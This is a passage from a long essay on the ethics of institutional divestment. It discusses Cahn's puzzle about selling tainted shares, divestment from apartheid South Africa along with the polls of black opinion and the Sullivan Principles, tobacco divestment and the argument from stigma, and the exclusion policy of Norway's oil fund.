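The philosopher Steven Cahn posed a puzzle about divestment in 1987. If it is immoral to own the shares, and immoral to entangle other people in immorality, then it is immoral to sell the shares, because every sale needs a buyer. Gordon and Sadowsky (1989), in *Morally Principled Divestiture?*, defended the puzzle against attempts to solve it. They think resigning from an immoral job is different, because the employer decides whether to hire a replacement, whereas a seller entangles the buyer directly.

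They mention one possible way out, which is to renounce the shares without selling them. Wexcombe would lose $10 million, and if the cigarette company then cancelled the shares, its remaining owners would gain that amount. It seems better to say that Wexcombe is responsible for what the company does on Wexcombe's behalf, while the pension fund, as a willing buyer that knows what the company makes, is responsible for its own decision to buy. But Wexcombe can't also say that the fund would have bought the shares from somebody else anyway, because under the taint argument that excuse isn't open to owners who don't want to sell.

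### "Someone else will buy"

INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, argues that if you sell your shares in the gun maker Smith & Wesson, someone who doesn't share your values buys them, and Americans buy as many guns as before. Any effect through the share price is probably small. *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports an estimate that ethical investing raises the targets' cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

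Sandberg (2008), in *The Ethics of Investing. Making Money or Making a Difference?*, criticises avoiding unacceptable companies as too rigid and ineffective, and instead defends making as much money as possible and giving it to good causes. Wexcombe could keep its cigarette shares and send the $500,000 a year to a cancer hospital. If other shares paid only 4%, selling would cut the gift to $400,000 without reducing smoking. Only the $100,000 difference counts in favour of keeping the shares, since Wexcombe can give away the income from any investment.

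Langtry would answer that it matters who does wrong as well as how much wrong gets done, so people who can't prevent a crime should still keep out of it. William Irvine replies differently in *The ethics of investing* (1987), rejecting both a flat ban on investing in evil companies and the benefit argument. He tells investors to ask whether their kind of investment, if many people made it, would enable others to do wrong. Pointing to the next buyer is then no defense, because the question already covers that buyer. In *The Ethics of Investing* (1997), a reply to Irvine, Larmer calls the ban the "Evil-Company Principle" and Irvine's replacement the "Enablement Principle".

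Sandbu thinks such reasoning gives absurd results. Buying new shares does far more to enable a company than later trading does, so people who bought new BP shares decades ago would be more responsible for the 2010 oil spill than those who owned BP when it happened. That is a serious problem if the aim is to divide blame for the spill. It matters less to someone deciding whether to buy, and Irvine's question does at least direct attention to the investments that fund companies.

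Another reply is that a person can support wrongdoing without causing any of it. Williams (2018) observes in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* that an accomplice gives moral support to a criminal even if the crime would have happened anyway. Perhaps a university that keeps its shares after a public campaign supports the company in a similar way. But Williams applies the idea to practically everyone who takes part in a rich society, and doesn't think guilt or blame fits such cases well. This makes it hard to derive a special duty for shareholders from the idea.

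How serious the objection is depends on which duty the campaigners appeal to. In *The Morality of Divestment*, Moss (2017) separates arguments based on a duty not to cause harm from arguments based on a duty to help prevent dangerous climate change. An institution that wants to prevent climate change should choose whatever prevents the most, and selling shares may be one of the less effective options. An institution that only wants to avoid taking part in wrongdoing has less reason to care whether selling is effective, though it still has to explain how owning the shares amounted to taking part.

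### Clean hands

Critics sometimes call this attitude self-indulgent, because the seller seems to care more about its own purity than about the smokers. Gordon and Sadowsky discuss a version of this charge from the philosopher Daniel Cohen, who thought it self-righteous to divest merely to be rid of immoral holdings. They ask why such a person isn't "simply trying to avoid immorality". They are right that refusing to join in a wrong isn't vanity just because the wrong goes ahead. The charge is fairer when the refusal leaves the victims worse off, as it would if Wexcombe sold the week before its vote could have forced a change. Langtry's exception for investors who can stop the misbehaviour covers that case.

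Sandberg and Nilsson (2011) surveyed ethical investors and found considerable support both for keeping one's money pure and for using it to make a difference. Many respondents held both views and struggled to choose between them.

Oberdiek argued in The Daily Gazette that anyone who refuses to benefit from fossil fuels should do so consistently, "all the way down", but students fly home for the holidays and everyone needs heat. This asks too much, because most moral duties make some allowance for how hard they are to meet. A college can replace oil shares in an afternoon, but a student in Pennsylvania can't do without heating in January. The demand for consistency is harder to answer when it applies to money the college has already made. If oil profits are too tainted to accept next year, a college that sells its shares needs a reason to keep the profits from the last twenty years.

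## Apartheid and the call from those who suffered it

American students who wanted their universities to cut ties with South Africa had a good reply to anyone who accused them of caring only about their own moral purity. Black South Africans had been asking for this since the late 1950s, and their leaders had accepted that it would cause hardship. For many campaigners, that request was the strongest reason to withdraw. People who want to help the victims of a wrong should presumably start with what the victims ask for, and this argument doesn't require a theory of agency or tainted profits.

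### From Luthuli to the unions

In April 1959 the movement led by the African National Congress (ANC) launched a boycott at home and hoped for support abroad, as Ainslie recounts in *Behind the Boycott*. That December the ANC's president, Albert Luthuli (also spelled Lutuli), asked the British public to stop buying South African produce for a month. The leaders of the South African Indian Congress and the small Liberal Party signed the appeal with him. In their *Joint Statement by Chief Albert Lutuli, Dr. G.M. Naicker and Peter Brown* (1959), the three explained why they needed help from abroad. They had tried petitions, passive resistance and boycotts of their own, but strikes were illegal and most of their supporters were too poor for their spending to have much effect.

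British critics were already objecting that a boycott would hurt black workers. Readers of the Finchley Press, a north London newspaper, argued about it that July in letters collected as *For and against the boycott* (1959). Luthuli and the other signatories conceded that non-white people might be the first to suffer, but said that "every organisation which commands any important Non-White support" wanted the boycott anyway, because the alternative was endless discrimination. Campaigners in Britain reprinted their statement as *Appeal from Chief Luthuli* (1960), and the Anti-Apartheid Movement based its boycotts on it for the next 35 years.

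The government banned the ANC in 1960, after police shot dead dozens of protesters at Sharpeville. Luthuli then made a much broader appeal with Martin Luther King. Their *Joint statement* (Lutuli and King, 1962) warned of a racial war unless pressure from inside and outside the country forced the government to come to terms with the majority. They asked readers to press their governments for sanctions and not to "trade or invest in South Africa". They sought sponsors in letters such as *To Bertrand Russell* (1962), and more than a hundred people around the world signed up. In another letter, which South African History Online reproduces, Luthuli wrote that "we cannot win equality without the help of the outside world".

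The black trade unions had more to lose, since their members' jobs were at stake. In a June 1984 policy statement quoted in Reed's *Sanctions and Disinvestment* (1986), the union federation FOSATU expressed concern for its members' livelihoods but concluded that the pressure for disinvestment had done some good and "should therefore not be lessened". In late 1985 a larger federation, COSATU, resolved at its founding congress to support "disinvestment or the threat of disinvestment". The mention of a threat matters because a company that has left can no longer threaten to leave. Reed, a Marxist, wanted workers abroad to enforce sanctions themselves and thought it foolish to rely on foreign capitalists.

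South African law made it dangerous to advocate disinvestment, so for years Desmond Tutu, the Anglican bishop who won the 1984 Nobel Peace Prize, spoke of "pressure" instead. In April 1986 he openly called for punitive sanctions, though at times afterward he asked only for sanctions aimed at freeing political prisoners and starting negotiations.

### What the request adds

Suppose that in 1985 Wexcombe owned shares in an American carmaker with a factory in Port Elizabeth. Once the workers' own unions had asked for pressure, its trustees could not fairly call American students paternalistic for deciding that African workers should give up their wages for freedom. The charge would have been fair if the students had thought of it themselves, but by rejecting the unions' request, the trustees would have been claiming to know better than the workers what was good for them.

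Luthuli and the union leaders also knew more than the trustees did about what might move the South African government. Opponents often said that a boycott would only unite white people behind the government, but Ainslie pointed out that some firms had already gone against government policy by making concessions to the boycott inside South Africa. Such knowledge is valuable but limited. A union organiser in Port Elizabeth could judge how employers reacted to threats, but had no special insight into whether selling shares in New York would threaten anyone.

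Accepting hardship on other people's behalf is harder to justify. When a union votes to strike, even the members who voted against it have had a say. Black South Africans had no national vote, the government had banned their largest party, and most workers belonged to no union. Luthuli had a far better claim to speak for them than anyone in London did, but a man who lost his job at the car factory could still say he had never agreed to it. He hadn't agreed to apartheid either, and the trustees would still have imposed hardship on him if they had left things as they were. Campaigners could at least ask organisations of black South Africans, but no such organisations exist for the people whom AI may endanger in the future.

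Black South Africans wanted foreigners to stop trading with and investing in the country, which was more than a university could bring about. Their request gave Wexcombe a good reason to want the carmaker out, but selling its shares to another investor would not close the factory. Wexcombe still needed the argument from leverage or stigma to explain why selling would help. If it gave this much weight to a request that companies leave, it also ought to consider any request that they stay.

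### The case for staying

Mangosuthu Buthelezi argued against sanctions for years, on moral and practical grounds, and insisted that most black South Africans agreed with him. He led the Zulu-based movement Inkatha and was chief minister of KwaZulu, one of the "homelands" that the government had set up for black people. His opponents thought his office compromised him. In 1991 the government admitted that it had secretly paid for Inkatha rallies, and defended the money as part of its fight against sanctions. But Buthelezi had opposed sanctions long before those payments.

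Helen Suzman, for 13 years the only member of parliament to oppose apartheid consistently, thought that sanctions would ruin the economy a democratic government would one day inherit. Like many liberals, she expected growth to give black workers the power to demand change. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *An Investment Strategy to Undermine Apartheid* supported this argument with figures. Black people made up about three quarters of the workforce and half of its skilled workers. The government had legalised their unions in 1979, and their wages had doubled over the next three years. The report concluded that disinvestment would mainly weaken black workers' bargaining power. But the unions whose strength this argument relied on were asking for economic pressure.

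Ronald Reagan's administration condemned apartheid but kept talking to the South African government and encouraged American companies to stay, a policy it called "constructive engagement". George Shultz, the secretary of state, defended this policy at a conference in June 1986, in remarks that appear in the Reagan Library's *U.S. Policy towards South Africa* (1986). He said that American companies had improved conditions for their workers and paid for education, and would be useful if the country reached a settlement. He also asked, "Where are you when you're not there any more?", because he feared that America would lose what influence it had by leaving.

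Shultz admitted that this influence was small, since American companies accounted for about 1% of total investment in South Africa. That figure weakens his case as much as it supports it, because it suggests that withdrawal might not hurt the government much, but also that these companies were unlikely to bring it down by being good employers.

South Africa's Catholic bishops took a position between the two camps. They thought economic pressure was justified and should perhaps increase, but not if it would leave a liberated country with an unworkable economy.

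### What the polls found

In March 1985 the Embassy of South Africa (1985) wrote to George Crockett, a congressman from Michigan, and enclosed statements by black leaders and trade unionists who opposed disinvestment. Eighteen months later a sociologist at the University of Michigan's Center for Afroamerican and African Studies (1986) sent Crockett a book of survey results that showed support for it.

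Lawrence Schlemmer, a sociologist at the University of Natal, ran the best-known survey on the embassy's side. In 1984 his interviewers questioned 451 black factory workers in the Transvaal and Port Elizabeth, 55 of whom worked for American companies, and another 100 in Durban. Schlemmer reported their answers to several differently worded questions in *Overseas investment in SA*. One question presented the opinions of two men, Samuel and Joseph. Samuel says foreigners should stop buying South African goods and stop building factories, to frighten the government into ending apartheid. Joseph says they should carry on because it makes jobs for everyone. Three quarters of the workers agreed with Joseph.

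Another question offered three choices. Of the respondents, 59% wanted American companies to build as many factories as they could, and 32% wanted them to operate only if they paid high wages and helped with pensions and housing, even if that meant fewer jobs. The other 9% wanted them to leave altogether. Support for withdrawal was only slightly higher among trade union members, at 13%.

Over a third of these workers said they would join a mass political strike, and Schlemmer didn't think they were timid. He argued that they had weighed their politics against their need for work, and that activists who claimed to act for them should listen. The American State Department apparently paid for the survey, since Time reported that it had financed a study of black production workers that reached the same conclusion. The funding is a reason to look carefully at the questions, though Schlemmer published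 their wording.

A year later, Mark Orkin of the Community Agency for Social Enquiry got a very different result. In *Disinvestment, the struggle, and the future* (Orkin, 1986), he reported a survey of black people in the cities in which about a quarter wanted outright disinvestment, half wanted it under certain conditions and a quarter opposed it. He combined the first two groups and reported that 73% supported some form of disinvestment.

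A second survey by Orkin in 1987 covered 800 people, most in rural areas. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Blacks do back sanctions, warns survey* (1987), 21% wanted sanctions until the government surrendered power. Another 46% wanted them until it lifted the state of emergency, freed political prisoners, unbanned political organisations and abandoned apartheid. Only 26% opposed sanctions.

The surveys conflict partly because of what happened between them. A long uprising in the black townships began in September 1984, and in July 1985 the government declared a state of emergency. In a Gallup poll published in September 1985, 77% of urban black people favoured sanctions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *S. Africa Blacks Give U.S. Firms Low Mark on Apartheid* (1985). Schlemmer accepted that opinion had shifted, and thought many people had come to expect liberation and to see any hardship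 along the way as temporary.

The two researchers also classified conditional answers differently. Schlemmer counted workers who wanted American companies to meet conditions as supporters of investment, whereas Orkin counted people who wanted conditional disinvestment as supporters of disinvestment. If Schlemmer had added the 32% who wanted conditions to the 9% who wanted companies out, he could have reported 41% in favour of restricting investment, which would still have been a minority but much less embarrassing for the campaign.

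The wording of both men's questions was also slanted. Orkin named the political figures who supported each option, so anyone who opposed sanctions in 1987 had to side with the president, P. W. Botha, as well as with Buthelezi and white businessmen. Schlemmer said he was surprised that as many as 26% did. Orkin replied that people needed to know which parties stood behind each policy. Voters in an election do need to know that, but including the names makes the answers hard to read as opinions about sanctions. Schlemmer's questions had a different slant, because they set a definite gain in jobs against a mere hope of frightening the government. He defended this by saying that black South Africans had great, and often unrealistic, faith in the West's power over their government.

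Support for sanctions depended largely on their effect on jobs. When Orkin asked in 1987 whether people would support sanctions that put black workers out of work, 60% would accept no job losses, 26% would accept some and 14% would accept any number. Since 67% had just supported sanctions, at least 27% of the sample must have wanted sanctions but refused to accept any job losses. White House briefing papers from July 1986 cited a survey by the Institute for Black Research, which had worked with Orkin, as showing that more than 73% would not support sanctions that increased black hardship. If this was the survey behind Orkin's book, as seems likely, Orkin and the White House were quoting different answers from the same people.

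The Investor Responsibility Research Center, an American organisation whose work campaigners had often used, reviewed the polls in 1988. *What will Kennedy say now?*, an article that defended Buthelezi, reports the center's findings. Most black South Africans did not support sanctions that would increase black unemployment, and between 14% and 26% supported sanctions whatever the consequences. Many more might have done so if convinced that jobs were safe. The center rejected the idea that fear of the authorities had distorted the results, because the state seemed more interested in silencing public figures than ordinary people.

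So campaigners could truthfully say that the main black organisations had asked for economic pressure, and from 1985 that most urban black people wanted some form of it, but not that most had agreed to lose their jobs for it. COSATU's members felt this problem keenly. Many would have preferred comprehensive sanctions that disabled the government quickly, but companies and foreign governments acted piecemeal, which hurt workers while white South Africans hardly noticed.

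### The Sullivan Principles

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971, soon after Campaign GM, and urged the company to leave South Africa. The company stayed, and Sullivan then tried to make staying respectable through a code of conduct, which he and 12 American companies announced in March 1977. Companies that signed promised to desegregate their workplaces, treat and pay workers equally, train black employees and promote them into management, and improve housing, schooling and health outside work.

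A consulting firm, Arthur D. Little, graded the companies each year, so investors could judge them by their conduct without sending anyone to South Africa. One state law, described in papers of the Alaska Legislature, required one of the top two grades, a refusal to supply strategic goods to the South African government, and respect for workers' right to strike.

In Schlemmer's survey, 74% of workers thought that American companies paid black workers better than South African ones did, as did 67% of the American companies' own employees. But a black manager with a good salary still had no vote and needed a permit to live in the city. When a Johannesburg consultant asked 80 black community leaders, managers and union officials about the code in 1985, 37% called it effective, 43% symbolic and only 5% useless. They complained of loopholes that let companies score well while changing little.

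Sullivan came to share much of this criticism. In 1984 he broadened the code to require companies to press for the repeal of apartheid laws. In 1985 he gave the government two years to end apartheid, and said he would call on American companies to leave if it failed. Yale never set such a deadline in its talks with oil companies. In June 1987, with the main apartheid laws still in force, Sullivan asked all American companies to leave within nine months and called for a trade embargo. Many companies kept following the code without him.

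In May 1986 Roger Smith, the chairman of General Motors, said that the best hope of resolving apartheid was for American companies to stay in South Africa. Five months later General Motors announced that it was selling its South African business to local managers. Unions had asked for pressure on the government, but such sales could leave workers with the same jobs and less say. After Coca-Cola withdrew, the South African Labour Bulletin reported that its former managers and the new firms sent workers back and forth without answering their questions. One worker who would once have "died" for Coke now hoped the firms involved would go bankrupt.

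### From campuses to Congress

Cities and states, which had much more money than most colleges, took up divestment in the early 1980s. By early 1985, at least three states and more than 20 cities had restricted investment of public funds in companies doing business in South Africa. Washington, D.C., passed a law in 1984 that gave its $650 million pension fund for teachers, police, firefighters and judges three years to divest fully, according to a list in the papers of the Alaska Legislature.

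In November 1984 police arrested Randall Robinson, who ran the lobbying group TransAfrica, and two other black leaders for refusing to leave the South African embassy in Washington. Protesters returned almost daily for a year. Celebrities and members of Congress joined them and got themselves arrested too. Meanwhile television showed the South African police beating and shooting people in the townships.

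Congress came close to passing sanctions in 1985. That September, Reagan forestalled them with an order that stopped imports of Krugerrands, South Africa's gold coins, restricted some loans to the government and banned computer sales to the agencies that enforced apartheid. The order delayed legislation by about a year. In June 1986 the House of Representatives passed a bill by Ron Dellums, a California Democrat, that would have ended nearly all trade and forced American companies out of South Africa. The Republican-controlled Senate preferred a milder bill, which the House accepted to get a law passed. Reagan vetoed it, but on 2 October the Senate completed the override by 78 votes to 21, and the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act became law.

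The Act banned new American investment in South Africa and imports of its coal, steel, uranium, textiles and farm produce. It let existing companies stay, though larger employers had to follow a code much like Sullivan's. Its conditions for lifting the sanctions included negotiations with black leaders and the release of political prisoners, among them the ANC leader Nelson Mandela. Orkin's respondents chose a similar list of demands the next year.

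Historians generally credit the divestment campaign with helping to cause this change in American politics. The share sales did little visible harm to companies, but every campus sit-in and pension fund vote made South Africa a local issue, until many Republicans no longer wanted to defend the president's policy. The campaign's part in driving companies out is harder to judge. Between January 1984 and 1988, 162 American firms left, while 150 still had investments or employees in the country. Most of those that gave a reason blamed the weak economy, although some admitted that pressure at home had become too much. Reed noted that a defiant speech by Botha in August 1985 set off the flight of capital that campaigners had sought for 25 years. Foreign banks were by then refusing to renew their loans. But Botha gave the speech during an uprising, and most historians give that resistance, rather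 than any foreign campaign, the largest share of the credit for ending apartheid.

The government released Mandela in February 1990. He toured the United States that summer, thanked campaigners and asked Congress to keep the sanctions in place. In September 1993, with elections agreed for the following April, he told the United Nations that the time had come to lift the sanctions. Investors who had sold at the ANC's request now had its approval to buy again.

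## Tobacco divestment and the argument from stigma

Campaigners for tobacco divestment could not say that the victims had asked for it, because smokers went on buying cigarettes, and many people thought smokers had only themselves to blame. The doctors who started the campaign thought it was immoral to profit from smoking, but they also hoped to turn public opinion against the industry. According to the argument from stigma, a university can help do this by selling its shares, even though someone else will buy them, because the public hears why the university sold.

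### How a bad name costs a company money

Ansar and colleagues describe how stigma develops. Campaigners accuse a company or an industry of violating a social norm, and the company gives its own account. People with no strong feelings on the matter hear both sides. If they hold the company responsible and reject its account, the accusation starts to override everything else they know about the company. Suppliers, staff and customers then gradually leave, and politicians avoid being seen with it. The process can stop early if the public accepts the company's explanation.

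The small groups that sell first own too few shares to hurt the companies financially, but they publicise the accusation against the industry. Famous universities and cities then make that accusation respectable. By the time it reaches the wider market, banks and large pension funds may exclude the industry routinely, without announcing it.

Suppose Wexcombe's cigarette company pays out $5 billion a year, and investors who want a 5% return value it at $100 billion. Wexcombe's sale of $10 million of shares doesn't change that valuation. But if years of bad publicity convince investors that there is a one in five chance of a law that would halve the company's profits, they will expect $4.5 billion a year on average and value the company at $90 billion. None of them needs to object to smoking on moral grounds. Ansar and colleagues think losses of this kind far outweigh any that sellers can cause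 by withholding money, and they regard restrictive laws as one of the most important ways stigma hurts an industry.

If a university condemned smoking but kept its tobacco shares, the condemnation would sound hollow because the university would still be collecting dividends from cigarettes. The physician Alan Blum recalled in *Colleges Must Eliminate Tobacco Stocks From Their Portfolios* (1990) that a local newspaper had made this point about Harvard, which owned tobacco shares while receiving $54 million in research grants from the National Cancer Institute in 1988.

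### From the doctors to the universities

The campaign began inside the American Medical Association (AMA). In 1978 a group of young doctors sent its executive director a confidential memo about the millions of dollars of tobacco shares in its members' retirement fund. *A Review of Divestment by Medical Organizations and Academic Institutions* (Blum and Daynard, 1994), a history by two campaigners, reports that the AMA dismissed the memo, replying that the companies were diversifying and that its investment managers had to seek the highest return. In 1981 the AMA's delegates voted to keep the shares, but the bad publicity that followed soon made it sell them. UCSF's *Secret tobacco industry documents show Philip Morris worked to preserve financial ties* (2004) dates the sale to 1986. On either account, the campaign had shamed a shareholder well before it visibly affected a cigarette company.

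Harvard was slow to sell its tobacco shares. In a 1988 memo reported by The Harvard Crimson, its advisory committee on shareholder responsibility pointed out that the university already refused to own shares in gambling and prostitution. Some members thought cigarettes might belong in the same category. Harvard then asked the companies how they marketed cigarettes in poor countries. According to Harvard's own account of its tobacco policy, some did not provide the information, and others disputed that tobacco causes disease or had decided not to follow the World Health Organization's marketing code. Harvard decided to sell in September 1989 and finished selling early in 1990. It said it could not influence the companies by remaining a shareholder and did not want to be associated with them, but it did not cite stigmatising the industry as a reason.

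The campaigners may have influenced Harvard's decision to announce the sale of its tobacco shares more than the sale itself. Philip Huang, a doctor studying at Harvard's public health school, helped to create a radio advertisement that accused Harvard's president of failing to lead on the issue. Blum and Daynard credit a member of Huang's group, Doctors Ought to Care, with persuading Harvard to divest. But Lewin (1990), in *Harvard and CUNY Shedding Stocks in Tobacco*, reported that the advertisement ran in May 1990, two months after Harvard had sold its last shares. Others told Lewin that Huang's campaign might help to explain why Harvard made the sale public. That would still have been an achievement, because a sale can stigmatise tobacco companies only if people know about it.

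The City University of New York (CUNY) voted nine to two that same month to sell tobacco shares worth about $3.5 million. One of its trustees told Lewin that the board had known nothing about Harvard's decision, although the timing made the two decisions look like the start of a cascade. Johns Hopkins sold its shares after a debate in 1991. At the University of Texas, one student persuaded half of the regents to vote for divestment, but the chairman broke the tie against it. The board banned smoking on campus as a consolation. As late as August 2004, at least five of America's 12 top-ranked medical schools belonged to universities that apparently had not divested.

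### Why cigarettes were an easy target

Cigarettes kill people who use them as the maker intends. A cigarette company could stop advertising to teenagers, but it had no way to make its main product safe. An American carmaker in South Africa, by contrast, could desegregate its factory and train black managers, although investors could argue about whether that was enough.

The science was also settled. The Surgeon General's report on smoking had come out in 1964, and by 1990 Blum could attribute 390,000 American deaths a year to smoking. Yet The Harvard Crimson reported that Philip Morris was still telling its shareholders there was "no conclusive proof" that smoking caused chronic disease. The evidence made it easy for the public to reject the company's claim. It also made owning tobacco shares awkward for universities. Blum argued that a university that kept them showed contempt for its own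 researchers' discoveries.

People who cared about ethical investment did not always object to tobacco. Blum once attended a seminar on ethical investment at which students and professors discussed nuclear power and South Africa for most of a day. When he suggested selling tobacco shares as well, a professor told him that nobody forces anyone to smoke. Blum then mentioned that Philip Morris had a large stake in a South African cigarette business, and the group immediately agreed that universities should sell. He had a good answer to the professor, which was that almost all new smokers were adolescents. But the evidence about smoking had been available to the group all along, and only the stigma of apartheid changed their minds.

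### Inside Philip Morris

Philip Morris's vice president for public affairs told Lewin that shareholders could use any criteria they liked, "and what can I say about it?" But privately the company worked hard to prevent divestment. Nathaniel Wander and Ruth Malone, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), traced these efforts through internal documents, most of which had become public through lawsuits.

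According to UCSF's summary of their work, Philip Morris reminded Johns Hopkins and Yale of its executives' donations, its endowed chairs and its research grants. It alternately offered the universities more research money and threatened to withdraw it. It also invited them to spend the profits from their tobacco shares on research coordinated with the industry's research centre. Johns Hopkins sold its shares, but the company managed to limit the consequences. Yale considered formal divestment in 1991 and 1998 and voted against it both times, according to the Yale Daily News.

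Philip Morris probably would not have gone to so much trouble over one university if it had been worried only about its share price. According to Wander, the company wanted to be seen contributing to medical research, to offset the harm done by its cigarettes. Medical schools had their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry, since 52 of the 95 that replied to a 1992 survey cited by Blum and Daynard took research money from it.

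Philip Morris considered giving up cigarettes. In 1990 its vice chairman proposed spending two years trying to improve the climate for the tobacco business, and getting rid of it if that failed. In 1994 senior managers asked the board to split the food and cigarette businesses into separate companies, but withdrew the plan a month later on their lawyers' advice. These proposals are the best evidence that stigma can influence a company's leaders, but they are weaker evidence for divestment, because the executives were mainly worried about lawsuits, hostile journalists, a boycott of the company's Kraft foods and low staff morale. Analysts told them that investors marked the shares down by about 40%, but attributed this to the risk of losing in court.

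Philip Morris chose to repair its image instead. McDaniel and Malone (2012) found that an internal group considered leadership in corporate responsibility essential to the company's survival and urged senior managers to pursue it. In 2001 the parent company announced that it would rename itself Altria. Ansar and colleagues call such efforts stigma dilution. They cite research suggesting that disapproval of Philip Morris fell after it moved into food, even as it strengthened its position as the world's leading cigarette maker.

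### The states sue, then sell

State pension funds, which had much more money than universities, took up the issue after the lawsuits began. Mississippi sued the industry in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers, and other states followed. Campaigners pointed out that states were suing cigarette companies while their pension funds owned shares in them. *Keeping Public Institutions Invested in Tobacco* (Wander and Malone, 2007) reports that campaigners asked whether such investments were ethical, whether they made sense for a government that also paid for health care, and whether they were prudent when the industry faced so many legal challenges.

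Philip Morris preferred to discuss divestment only as a question of financial prudence. It insisted that funds existed to earn high returns for their members, and it commissioned a study from the investment consultants Wilshire Associates to support its case. By 2001 Wilshire was advising the University of California on its $53 billion portfolio. The Daily Bruin (2001) reported that Wilshire made no recommendation about tobacco but warned the university of a "slippery slope" towards excluding ever more kinds of shares. The university still sold its tobacco holdings that year.

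In 1997 Florida voted to sell $825 million of tobacco shares, and Washington state voted to sell a week later. Washington's governor said the lawsuits would make tobacco a poor investment for years. The Spokesman-Review reported that the state's lung association called the vote a historic acknowledgment that the state should not profit at the expense of public health. If the public agreed with the lung association, the sale could stigmatise the industry whatever the governor's motive. Ansar and colleagues' definition of divestment excludes sales made for financial reasons, although they count several of these state funds among the later stages of the tobacco campaign.

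Blum and Daynard foresaw the difficulty in 1994, when the Tobacco Divestment Project was deciding whether to advertise the financial risks or keep to the moral argument. A financial argument for selling shares can later become an argument for buying them. A consultant at Wilshire later said in The New York Sun's *Big Funds Eye Reinvesting in Tobacco Firms* that the share price already reflected the risks by the time the funds finished selling. Some funds were then considering buying back in. CalPERS, a large California public pension fund, voted to divest in 2000, and its staff later proposed lifting the ban. Its investment committee rejected the proposal by nine votes to three and extended the ban to outside managers, according to Truth Initiative's *California state pension fund extends tobacco divestment*.

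The campaign now concentrates on banks and insurers as well as shareholders. Tobacco Free Portfolios, founded in 2015, asks institutions to pledge not to invest in tobacco companies or provide them with financial services. Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek (2024), in *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments*, count 210 signatories with more than $18 trillion between them. As with fossil fuel commitments, this figure is the size of the institutions rather than the amount they sold. *Institutional investment in addictive industries* examined the reasons signatories give for their policies and found that they most often mention their reputation and compliance with international norms. This is what one would expect if stigma had spread among investors, although institutions may also choose the reasons that sound best in a public report.

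### Other industries

Stigma has worked unevenly elsewhere. The cosmetics company Revlon left South Africa after customer groups threatened a boycott, and Motorola gave up its defence business because of bad press. But most arms makers escape public disapproval. Ansar and colleagues cite a study of the 210 largest weapons companies between 1996 and 2007, which found that operating in several kinds of business diverted attention from the stigmatised one. The campaign over Darfur helped to produce an American law on Sudan in 2007, but Asian national oil companies had little reason to care what American students thought of them and kept producing oil there.

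In 2013 Ansar and colleagues predicted that stigma would cost fossil fuel companies billions without threatening their survival, and that coal would suffer most. To show how stigma lowers a company's value, they compared ExxonMobil with the Russian oil company Rosneft. Rosneft produced slightly more oil, but investors valued it at $88 billion and ExxonMobil at $407 billion. The comparison illustrates their argument poorly because, by their own account, investors distrusted the way Rosneft was run. That distrust is a worry about getting paid, which investors can have about a company that carries no moral stigma, and ExxonMobil could be disreputable and still pay its shareholders reliably.

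BP's recovery is more relevant. It rebranded itself "Beyond Petroleum", and by 2001 it was the most valuable brand in the oil industry. American officials fiercely condemned the company after its 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but in October 2011 they let it start drilling a new deepwater well there.

### What else was happening to tobacco

Ansar and colleagues found that campaigners had won restrictive laws in almost every case they reviewed. Their first example for tobacco is the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which became law in 1970, eight years before the young doctors wrote to the AMA, so divestment can't have caused it. In the mid-1990s, too, the state funds sold their tobacco holdings after the lawsuits, and partly because of them.

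Taxes and health campaigns were also reducing smoking. In November 1988, before Harvard had decided to sell, Californians voted for a tax of 25 cents a pack, and a fifth of the proceeds went to anti-tobacco programmes. *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement* reports that adult smoking in the state fell from 22.7% in 1988 to 14.0% in 2006. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* records that the lawsuits ended in a 1998 settlement, which required the industry to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. By 2013, all the institutions that had ever divested from tobacco had sold only about $5 billion of shares. The tobacco companies were then worth $500 billion, and their value had grown by nearly 15% a year since 1995.

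That growth is strong evidence against the view that stigma makes an industry poor, though not against the claim that it helped to pass laws. The companies raised prices and sold more cigarettes in developing countries, where a divestment vote at Harvard had little effect. Supporters of ethical investing have mostly stopped claiming that they can raise the industry's cost of capital. The finance professor Meir Statman, whom Ansar and colleagues quote, described calls for divestment as banners that rallied people to political action, which then produced the taxes and settlements.

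The argument from stigma is plausible but hard to test. One could compare states whose pension funds sold tobacco shares with states whose funds kept them, and see which raised cigarette taxes faster. But the states most hostile to tobacco were also the most likely to sell, so divestment would look effective even if it did nothing. Philip Morris's papers avoid part of this problem because they record what executives feared at the time. They show that the company thought divestment was worth fighting, but they don't show that any legislature would have voted differently without it.

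## Controversial weapons and the Norwegian oil fund

Funds in many countries have copied the way Norway's state-owned oil fund decides which companies it won't own. For about twenty years an independent council investigated companies and published its advice, as Tollersrud recounts in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (2026), an analysis for the broadcaster NRK. The official purpose followed the taint argument, which was to keep Norwegians from owning part of a grave wrong. Publishing the advice can also stigmatise a company, but that was not the official purpose. Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of the central bank who led a review of the fund's ethics in 2026, said the fund was not for influencing companies and never had been, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026).

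Supporters of this approach think exclusion should follow a published rule, because the money belongs to millions of people who disagree about ethics, and neither a minister nor a fund manager should impose personal convictions on them. They also think the purpose of exclusion should be to avoid owning part of what a company does next, since selling shares can't undo what it has already done.

Suppose one mining company used forced labour for ten years, then closed the mine and compensated the workers, while another opened such a mine last year and plans a second. The first company has done far more harm, but managers who judge companies by the harm they expect in future would exclude only the second. Anyone who sees exclusion as a punishment will find this too lenient. The fund would also keep ten years of profits that it should give up if it is wrong to benefit from harm.

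### The Graver committee

The fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, invests Norway's oil revenue for present and future generations. It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund. Tollersrud puts its value at more than 22 trillion kroner, and NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) says it invests in more than 7,000 companies.

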